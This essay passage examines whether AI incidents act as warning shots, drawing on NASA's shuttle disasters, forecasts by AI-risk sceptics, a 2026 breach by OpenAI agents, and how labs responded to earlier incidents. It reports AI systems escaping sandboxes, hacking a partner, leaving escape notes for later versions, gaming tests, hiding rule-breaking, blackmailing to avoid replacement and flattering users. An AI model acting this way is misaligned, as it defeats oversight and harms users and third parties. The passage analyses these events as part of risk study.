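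In terms of the earlier example, NASA had decided that its boosters were noisy but safe. That was possible, but each safe landing was only weak evidence for it, and a thorough analysis of the hazard would have been a better test. According to Vaughan, NASA stopped flights to repair clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it lacked the time and money to fully study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

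NASA's structure made the mistake hard to correct. Senior officials got their information from the project engineers, so each review tended to confirm the engineers' earlier judgement. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their budget and authority, and could not run independent tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way NASA was organised hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew it existed.

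### Columbia repeats the pattern

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase fell from Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke apart when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's design rules had required the tank to shed no debris. But debris struck Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes engineers as saying they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle for that flight if they had known about the debris in advance. Spaceflight Now's *20 years after Columbia disaster, lessons learned still in sharp focus* (2023) reports that foam hit the heat shield on every flight.

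During the Challenger inquiry, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, mentioned a contractor's concerns about foam as an example of how well the programme managed risk. Seventeen years later, a few days after the loss of Columbia, his successor Ron Dittemore held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and said he doubted that foam had caused the accident. "We were comfortable with it," he said. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people throughout NASA had "tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification".

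After Challenger, NASA reviewed its whole list of critical parts, kept better records of anomalies and let engineers take part in every stage of the reviews before a flight. But Vaughan points out that it did not give its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had recommended. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, and a run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. Repairing the O-rings also did not change how NASA judged other faults that had not yet caused an accident.

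There are two reasons for caution about this history. The board's diagnosis closely matches Vaughan's, but this is not independent confirmation, because she worked on its staff and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Researchers also chose these cases because they ended in disaster. An organisation may accept many minor faults that really are harmless, and nobody investigates those. Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention to where the changes made after Challenger failed, and away from any accidents they prevented.

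Even so, documents from before Challenger answer part of this objection. Marshall's engineers described the danger years in advance and explained how it could destroy a shuttle, so the warning was clear before the accident.

### What makes people read a near miss as a warning

Visible harm has the best experimental support of the features that can keep a near miss from making people less cautious. In the 2015 hurricane experiment, conspicuous bad effects were enough to prevent the drop in precautions. Stressing how close the event came to disaster can have a similar effect, so whoever writes the incident report may influence how people react to the event.

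People also need a clear account of how the event could have become much worse. NASA stopped flying when it found a cracked fuel duct because engineers could easily see what would happen if the duct failed. Damaged foam and scorched rings had less obvious consequences, as do many AI failures. If an agent ignores an instruction and posts its results on a public website, a worried researcher may consider it a loss of control, while a colleague may think the program got confused and did its job in the wrong place.

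How people interpret a near miss depends partly on their own dispositions. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) presents a questionnaire for measuring a person's tendency to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. If that tendency is fairly stable, the people who take an AI incident as a warning may be mainly those who were already inclined to worry.

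Managers can also influence how people interpret a near miss. Dillon, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and a NASA official studied anomalies on the agency's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's importance. This is a correlation in one agency's records, so something else could have changed both the leaders' messages and the staff's reports. But unlike the scenario experiments, it draws on real decisions over two decades.

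A recent disaster also changes how people see later near misses. When the shuttle Discovery returned to flight in July 2005, its tank shed a large piece of foam. According to BTW Media, NASA paused flights again and redesigned part of the tank. NASA had treated foam loss as a maintenance problem before the Columbia disaster, but now treated it as a reason to stop flying. This suggests that NASA can learn, but the change came after a catastrophe, so it offers little hope that near misses will prevent the first one.

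### From individuals to companies

A company can guard against its employees' biases by requiring staff to investigate every sandbox escape, whatever the result, and by putting someone in charge who does not need the product to ship. OpenAI became more cautious after the escape to GitHub, even though the event was harmless and the company could have taken it as a success.

AI labs also have an advantage over NASA because they can repeat a test thousands of times and measure how often an agent misbehaves. NASA had only two dozen shuttle flights before Challenger. A measured rate, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute reported for its own cybersecurity tests, makes it harder to overlook how common the precursors are.

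It is much harder to measure how often such an event would end in disaster. Labs cannot safely find out by letting agents cause as much harm as they can, and the answer may change with every new model. An escape that did no harm because the agent had no use for its freedom is poor evidence that a later agent with greater abilities and different aims would also do no harm.

An organisation can also react worse than the people who work for it. At NASA, some engineers recognised the danger in the O-rings, but schedules, budgets and the chain of command had more influence than their judgement on whether the shuttle flew. An AI lab may face similar pressure, since it could lose customers or fall behind a competitor if its managers treat an ambiguous event as a serious warning. Many participants in the experiments chose the comforting interpretation even though they had no such reasons to prefer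 it.

Researchers know less about how people decide together when they interpret a near miss differently. Dillon says it is an open question whose view will prevail if some members of a group have come to see a hazard as a near disaster and others as proof of their resilience. In a lab, that probably depends on who has the authority to stop a release.

Written safety frameworks could help, because a rule that requires a pause after a particular finding does not depend on how worried people feel. But such a rule does little good if the lab relaxes or ignores it. In the space shuttle program, NASA raised the limit on acceptable O-ring damage as the damage grew, and kept flying for almost 22 years with debris strikes that its design requirements forbade.

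## Whether sceptics of AI risk change their minds

Many sceptics of AI risk doubt that an AI system could cause a catastrophe at all, so they need much more persuading to treat an incident as a warning than NASA's engineers did. The engineers already knew that a failed booster joint could destroy a shuttle.

### What sceptics said would move them

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out what would change people's minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The worried group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100,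 meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. By the end, the two groups could state each other's arguments accurately, but they still disagreed about as much as before. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

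In an earlier tournament, four months of discussion also did not materially move either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Opponents in other fields seem to change their minds somewhat more often when they carry out research together. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried this reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

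The sceptics in the 2023 study mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments, and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would count for more. To measure how much more, the researchers asked both groups to forecast various events by 2030, and then to say how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each event happened. These are the median answers for the events closest to a warning shot:

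| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance that it happens | Sceptics' risk forecast if it does | Worried group's risk forecast if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes one disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |
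| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 30% |

This study's 0.25% figure for sceptics comes from the question about a single disaster. People sometimes mistakenly cite the study as showing that sceptics would go only from 0.10% to 0.25% after AI had killed 100,000 people or done $10 billion in damage. For the two escalating disasters, the sceptics' median was 0.32% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 1.3% when they spent about an hour. The longer version also came with clarifications, which excluded harm that could have happened without recent advances in AI. With only eleven sceptics, the gap between the two answers may not mean much. On either figure, though, the typical sceptic would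 still think an existential catastrophe very unlikely after a disaster far worse than any near miss.

The question about self-copying models did the most to bring the groups together, and was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. But for a typical pair, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, mainly because the worried participants would become less worried if evaluators had found nothing by 2030. Some sceptics also distrusted the people who would report such a finding. One, under the alias Eve, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically passed a self-copying test.

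Another sceptic, Blake, considered a case much closer to the incidents of 2026. A moderator asked him to imagine an AI system that was given a harmless task, such as booking a table for dinner, and tried to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown while doing it. Blake said this alone would not change his forecast much, because he already found such behaviour plausible. Proof that the system had caused physical harm would change his forecast a little. It would change more if the harm continued or grew worse, but still not radically, because he thought it would be so hard to kill everyone by 2100.

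A third sceptic, Gus, thought that published examples of AI models pursuing resources or self-preservation would simply mean that "AI will not be trusted to be agentic". Labs have since published such examples and still deployed agents.

### Why a serious event moves the numbers so little

Part of the explanation is that a confident sceptic has to consider very persuasive evidence unlikely. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

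The Hugging Face breach fits the question about disabling an AI system fairly well. The question required a developer to try to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million, after the system did something such as hacking on its own initiative. In a statement quoted by Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI said afterwards that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. If the prototype cost that much, which seems likely, an event that the median sceptic gave a 5% chance of happening by 2030 had happened by mid-2026. According to the sceptics' own forecasts, this should have raised their estimate of the risk to about 0.20%.

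Arguably, the sceptics should change their estimate by more. The worried group had given the same event a 30% chance, six times the sceptics' figure. Suppose a sceptic's 0.10% estimate comes entirely from a small chance that the worried group is right and the true risk is 25%. The sceptic must then think there is a 0.4% chance that the group is right (0.10 / 25). If the event happens, the odds of the group being right are multiplied by six, which raises that chance to about 2.4% and the sceptic's estimate of the risk to about 0.6%.

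A sceptic who fully credited the other side for its better forecast should therefore have raised their estimate of the risk about sixfold, which would still have left it below 1%. Two more surprises of the same strength would bring the estimate to about 12%. This is a reason to expect a series of failures to shift sceptics' views more than any single one, provided each shows something new, since three break-ins with the same cause are not independent pieces of evidence.

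These forecasts are also a poor measure of how much caution a person would support, because they combine beliefs about how dangerous AI is with beliefs about how well people would respond. Blake pointed out that a limited failure could lower the risk by alarming people. When the worried participants spent an hour on the escalating disasters, their median forecast was 17% if the disasters happened and about 23% if they did not, perhaps because some of them thought the same. So a sceptic could take a disaster very seriously and still give a low forecast because he expected everyone else to take it seriously too.

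Many of the sceptics thought their own low forecasts were worryingly high. Blake wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which is more than enough to justify delaying a product by a few weeks. Premise 3 is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks, because a sceptic has to accept only that the danger is worth some sacrifice to reduce.

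Superforecasters, however, do not run AI labs and had no product to delay. AI Impacts has surveyed a group much closer to the labs, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The samples differed, and a median can stay the same while individuals change their minds in both directions. Still, the median was the same before and after the release of ChatGPT, and it was already fifty times the median sceptic's forecast. Many AI researchers may have accepted a substantial risk for years without thinking they had to stop.

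Traders who bet on how labs would react to an incident were not hopeful either. The market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* stood at 18% in December 2025. Under its rules, a lab could count as having changed course if it publicly called an event a warning shot and announced a shift in priorities. At least two of six named organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, had to react. That is a fairly low bar, since making an announcement is much easier than delaying a model.

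### How people explain a failure away

One weakness of the forecasting study was that participants could interpret the same question differently. If asked whether an AI system would resist being shut down, a worried participant might picture a system holding off a government, while a sceptic might picture a trivial event that met the definition only on paper. People can also interpret a real incident differently, because it usually leaves room for an ordinary explanation.

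Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 essay that sceptics might remain unconvinced even in an extreme case. He imagined a lab whose AI systems do most of its research. The lab's monitoring catches one of them trying to plant a backdoor in the training data for the next model, and investigators can think of no explanation except an attempt to escape. Shlegeris expected developers who already worried about escape attempts to be horrified. He feared that the others would treat the incident as one strange data point from systems that often do strange things. They could point to all the useful work the same systems had done without incident, and the pressure to keep using them would be enormous.

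A few weeks later Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described real events that were a milder version of this. An AI system built by the company Sakana had edited its own code to give itself more time on a task. OpenAI's o1 model, given a broken hacking exercise, had got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system. People had once talked about such behaviour as a line that AI should not cross, but these cases were so minor and easy to explain that hardly anyone was alarmed. Alexander expected people to react to later milestones in the same way.

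The breach of July 2026 was much harder to call minor, but it had many ordinary explanations. Alexander himself lists several in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. The agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking was a natural thing for them to try. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual restrictions so that they could do the test, and experts suspected that it had set up the test environment badly. AI systems had also been cheating on tests for years.

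Many people conclude that the agents only did what OpenAI told them to do. Alexander replies that this is what AI safety researchers had predicted. In their best-known thought experiment, an AI system is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it follows that instruction by turning the whole world into paperclips. An instruction never lists everything its author would object to, and nobody at OpenAI had thought to forbid a burglary.

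This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that obedience makes an AI system safe, but a weaker one to someone who accepts that the agents did wrong and blames the unusual test. If a badly built hacking exercise would have led to a break-in whether or not the model had a deeper fault, the break-in is weak evidence of one. We can settle the matter by looking for similar behaviour where that excuse does not apply, as in the escape to GitHub, where the model's task had nothing to do with hacking.

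Another is an episode at Anthropic a few months before the breach. While taking a test, its model Claude Mythos came across the answers on a badly configured machine. Researchers happened to be using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed the model working out how to hide what it had done. Astral Codex Ten takes this as proof that AI systems can know they are breaking the rules and carry on. The episode cannot show what the OpenAI agents knew, but it is evidence against the idea that such systems are merely confused.

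Heidy Khlaaf and others read the breach as a security lapse. A lab that took their advice would be safer, but this reading gives it no reason to ask why its agents tried so hard to cheat, so it could easily fix the lapse without addressing the cheating.

### Who was moved by the July breach

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Patrick O'Shaughnessy that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He said the company had paused training and might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Alexander, who reported the interview in Astral Codex Ten, was glad but puzzled. He thought an AI system hacking its way out of a test should not have surprised Altman, who had read the literature on AI risk and never dismissed it.

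Altman already believed in the danger and the breach made him feel it, so he was not a sceptic who changed his mind. Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between a feeling of risk and a calculated probability fits him well, except that in their experiments the near miss weakened the feeling. The difference is perhaps because a break-in at another company, with the police involved, is much more vivid than a paragraph about a storm. Altman was also describing his own company's conduct at an awkward moment, and Alexander allowed that the pause might have had a more mundane cause.

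Some of OpenAI's staff were also shaken. Alexander thought that Roon, an OpenAI researcher with a large following online, seemed spooked, though Roon still doubted that a slowdown by one company would achieve anything. More than a thousand employees of leading labs soon signed a petition for government help in pacing AI development, but we can't tell from the signatures how many of them had been sceptics a month earlier.

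The economist Tyler Cowen instead took some comfort from the breach, because the first serious case of its kind had done so little damage. This is the response to a near miss that one would expect from the experiments. Alexander compared it to a cancer patient who notices only a mild cough and decides that cancer can't be so bad. He argued that such an event shows people both that the danger is real and that its first appearance was mild. In his view, the mildness should count for little, because people already know how much damage hackers can do and that AI keeps getting better at hacking.

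Alexander is mostly right, though his comparisons assume part of what he needs to show. Doctors know that untreated cancer gets worse because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen how AI break-ins develop over the years. A harmless first case is some evidence that most will be harmless, but it is only one case, so Cowen was entitled to only a little reassurance.

Other people saw the breach as a reason to build more AI. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that the leading American models had refused to help his company because their safeguards misclassified its requests as an attack. The company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. That model analysed the records after the agents had already taken what they were looking for, and it did not identify the culprit. Delangue shared posts that praised it for a heroic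 defence, a story that suited a company whose business benefits from open models. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open tools for defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort.

These responses may be sincere. Hugging Face needed help that it could not get from American models. But anyone with a product or a policy to promote can interpret a complicated incident as support for it. An executive who thinks more AI is the answer to dangerous AI can take the breach seriously and still speed up AI development.

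Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, met more outright disbelief when he posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. Some people replied that the affair was a marketing stunt to impress investors. Newton thought this was ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and they had broken into a partner's systems. Others objected that software has no intentions, or that the model had merely imitated the hacker stories in its training data.

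Newton conceded that the training data probably influenced the agents, but he could not see why that should reassure anyone. If AI systems act out stories about rogue AI, they have many such stories to learn from. He also agreed that talk of a model's intentions can excuse its makers, but said that a lab can be responsible for a model it does not fully control. An attack on a company's servers is the same problem for the company whether or not the attacker has a mind.

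The replies on Bluesky show that a person can refuse to see the incident as a warning without disputing any technical detail. More evidence about what the agents did would be unlikely to persuade someone who objects to the word "intent" or assumes that OpenAI profits from every headline. The replies cannot show what the public thinks, because they were written to one journalist on one social network, and Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says that Bluesky is hostile to unpopular views.

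### Whether a few converts would be enough

Most sceptics do not control any safeguards. Even if every commentator who dismissed the breach had changed their mind, this would have delayed a model's release only if they had then influenced someone at a lab. Engineers have more power, since they build the monitoring and can raise objections from inside, but they usually cannot stop a release, as a chief executive can. The public influences labs mainly through how it votes and what it buys, and both work slowly.

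An optimist can therefore reply that it hardly matters whether most sceptics are persuaded. Kokotajlo's standard is that a warning should change the minds of more than half of them, but a lab can act without that. Altman's reaction seems to have been enough for OpenAI to pause some training within days, while people on Bluesky were still arguing about whether anything had happened.

That is a strong reply for one lab. But the leaders who reacted most visibly were already inclined to worry, so what happened in July is little evidence of how an incident would affect an executive who thinks AI risk is nonsense. Such an executive might still act to avoid lawsuits or lost customers. Those motives would give him reason to prevent failures that outsiders would notice, but much less reason to look for ones they wouldn't.

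A few sceptics who change their minds could also persuade others like them. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked their questions by how much the answers could be expected to change people's forecasts. For each group, the top question about the years to 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk, but the sceptics would not change their forecasts if well-known safety researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere conformity, because a change of mind by trusted peers suggests that they have learned something important.

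If executives and engineers behave similarly, one respected sceptic who changes his mind after an incident could do more to persuade them than many more warnings from people who were already worried. But a sceptic has to change his mind first, and the sceptics in the study put the chance of superforecasters doing so by 2030 at only 5%.

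## What AI companies changed after incidents before July 2026

Long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI companies had to respond to incidents in which their chatbots threatened people, encouraged their delusions or helped criminals. The companies usually accepted before long that something had gone wrong, so these cases show how they act once they acknowledge a problem. Mostly they made a quick fix and kept the product running.

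### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, in its Bing search engine. In long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, an early code name for the product. It made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Nobody reported lasting harm, so this was at most a near miss, and many observers thought the chatbot was imitating dramatic stories.

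In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing that after 15 or more questions the model could become confused or users could provoke it into an unsuitable tone. About ten days after the launch, in an update under the same title, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day. This was a small sacrifice for the company, because the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, according to its data.

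Microsoft began to relax the limits five days later, allowing six turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* reports that by 1 June the limits were 30 per conversation and 300 per day.

Relaxing a limit is reasonable if the company has fixed the underlying fault. But a year after Sydney, Microsoft was investigating similar behaviour in Copilot, the Bing chatbot's successor. Davalos and Bass (2024) report in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. Microsoft said that users had deliberately tricked the chatbot, and strengthened the filters that block such prompts. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had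 received a cruel reply to a question about suicide, said there was nothing sneaky about how he had asked it. The limit and the filters were both narrow fixes, because they restricted what people could type but left the model's tendency to turn hostile in place.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI went further after a failure in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was extremely sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

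*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision to release a ChatGPT update from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In trials, users preferred the updated version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with it and staff had set up a channel to discuss its flattery.

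OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) largely confirms this account. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It traced the fault to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

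OpenAI also promised to test new versions for sycophancy before release. It had not done so before, although its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI said it would also let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good. These changes addressed the decision that had gone wrong, since the staff who noticed the problem had only their impressions to set against favourable data.

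The withdrawal was incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March, though Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people continued to use the restored version.

OpenAI released a more thorough fix in August, just over three months later. It scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores to train its next model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where the latest GPT-4o had scored 0.145, and that sycophantic replies in early live use fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

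In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that same month that AI labs respond to such failures only by retraining the model until the bad behaviour is rare. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could trace the probable cause of the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to particular wires near a leaking coolant line. The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did identify what in its training had made the model worse. But OpenAI could not say what inside the model produced the flattery, so it had no way to remove it completely.

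Sycophancy has persisted. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in September 2026, using a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave in or flattered the user in 27.4% of 390 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 64.4%. The test was meant to be difficult, so these rates are not comparable with OpenAI's own figures. Telling Astra to put accuracy first cut its failures to 3.1%, but it then ignored or misrepresented users' feelings in 15.5% of a second set of scenarios, up from 0.9%. A lab can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy if it accepts a model that handles users' feelings worse.

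*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no upward trend in sycophancy over time across 102 models from 17 companies, all sent the same 60 opening messages. In the paper's experiment with 1,500 people, participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful than an ordinary one. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid extreme flattery, though not to remove the ordinary amount.

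### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The flattery seriously harmed some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and it gave him practical instructions shortly before his death in April.

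After his parents sued OpenAI in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had found much the same weakness two and a half years earlier in its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Pulipaka and colleagues still found the weakness in 2026, when 94% of the sycophantic failures in their test came after the model's first reply.

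After the suit, OpenAI began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and offered parents alerts if a child seemed to be planning either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that more than 170 mental health experts helped make. On the company's own measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. By January 2026, OpenAI was using software in most markets to predict which users were under 18.

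Outside evidence also suggests that ChatGPT became safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. The lawsuit cannot explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI released GPT-5 before the Raines sued. The company had been receiving strange emails from users since March, and its head of safety systems presented work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June.

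Character.AI, a smaller company whose users talk to invented characters, eventually made a more costly change by ending open-ended conversations for users under 18. A Florida mother had sued it in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company added protections for minors at once but took another year to end the conversations. By then it faced more lawsuits and growing pressure from politicians and regulators.

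OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it brought the model back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o until February 2026. Harrison Dupré, a journalist at Futurism, pointed out that the model was at the centre of several wrongful-death suits. But the reasons OpenAI (2026) gave were that newer models had gained the warmth users liked and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

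### Blackmail and hacking with Claude

The blackmail that Amodei describes happened in a staged test, so it was not a near miss. It first became known in May 2025, from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4. The model read emails saying that a newer system would replace it, and others revealing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

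In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the same day it reported that the model had attempted blackmail in a test. It introduced stricter safeguards with the release because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, not because of the blackmail. The blackmail result led mainly to more research. In June 2025, Anthropic extended the tests to 16 models, including some from its rivals.

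Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models hardly ever used blackmail in these tests. The fix seems to have worked, but the outputs of some of those models also mentioned more often that the situation seemed to be a test. This raises Carlsmith's worry that a model may have only learned to hide the behaviour.

Anthropic's other incident of 2025 did real damage. In September the company noticed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. They got into a few of them, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, closed the accounts, alerted the victims and the authorities, and improved its detection of such attacks. It made the campaign public in November.

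*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, reports that little came of this. The campaign made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Soon after the announcement, between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work, and the attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some about victims of domestic violence.

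There was also a near miss in the same period. The security company Dragos found that Claude had done most of the technical work in a breach of a large Mexican water utility. The attackers had not set out to reach the systems that control the utility's physical equipment, but Claude identified those systems as a valuable target and planned an attempt to break in, which failed.

These attacks show that Anthropic's improved detection did not stop serious misuse. It may have stopped other attacks, but nobody outside the company knows how many. Closing accounts is a natural response to criminals, who would look for another way in no matter what Anthropic did. But it cannot fix a model that picks out a water system on its own initiative.

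### When a regulator could stop the product

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, faced a very different response after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

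On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits Cruise needed to operate driverless cars in the state, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the taxi pull over, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

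Cruise's software change was a narrow fix, like a limit on chat length. Without the suspension, Cruise might have made that change and kept its cars running, but now it also had to satisfy someone outside the company before they could return. The state could also punish Cruise for failing to disclose information, whereas no authority could have taken ChatGPT off the market over an incomplete account of the April update.

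The comparison has limits because the collision had an obvious victim. Running robotaxis was also already very expensive, so the suspension only partly explains why General Motors gave up. The state suspended only Cruise, and its competitor Waymo continued to operate.

### The responses compared

| Case | Narrow fix | Change of process | Delay or withdrawal | Lasting limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
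| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Shorter conversations, later better filters | None announced | None | None |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | New standing instructions | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch | Update withdrawn within days | None |
| Teenagers' deaths, OpenAI | Parental alerts, age prediction | Searches for signs of self-harm; advice from clinicians | None directly attributed to the suits | None |
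| Teenager's death, Character.AI | Protections for minors | None announced | Open-ended chat closed to minors | None |
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail, 2025 | Later models trained to behave better | Wider testing, including rivals' models | None | None |
| Hacking with Claude, 2025 | Accounts closed | Better detection | None | None |
| Cruise collision, 2023 | Software recall | New leadership | Permits suspended by the state | Owner stopped funding robotaxis |

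Some of these responses fit more than one column. For example, GPT-5's training against sycophancy was broader than a filter but did not remove the cause. But under any reasonable sorting, none of the chatbot incidents led a company to limit its next model's capabilities.

But seven famous cases are a poor sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined a much larger one, the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm and near harm and is modelled on the databases that airlines learn from. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Its editors had marked 163 of those reports, about 48 incidents, as containing a response from the organisation responsible.

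Richards and colleagues sorted all the incidents by who built the system, who ran it and which of eight groups it harmed, such as users, employees or the general public. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents marked as having a response. Some of the 163 supposed responses recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, and others were remarks a company made when a journalist or regulator asked, often to blame the user or a supplier. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Those five promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned. OpenAI's account of the update that made its model flatter users, published two months after the data were collected, was unusually informative by comparison.

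Responses were more common when nobody knew who was responsible. Incidents in which a single known organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than those responsible. For example, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and politicians proposed new laws.

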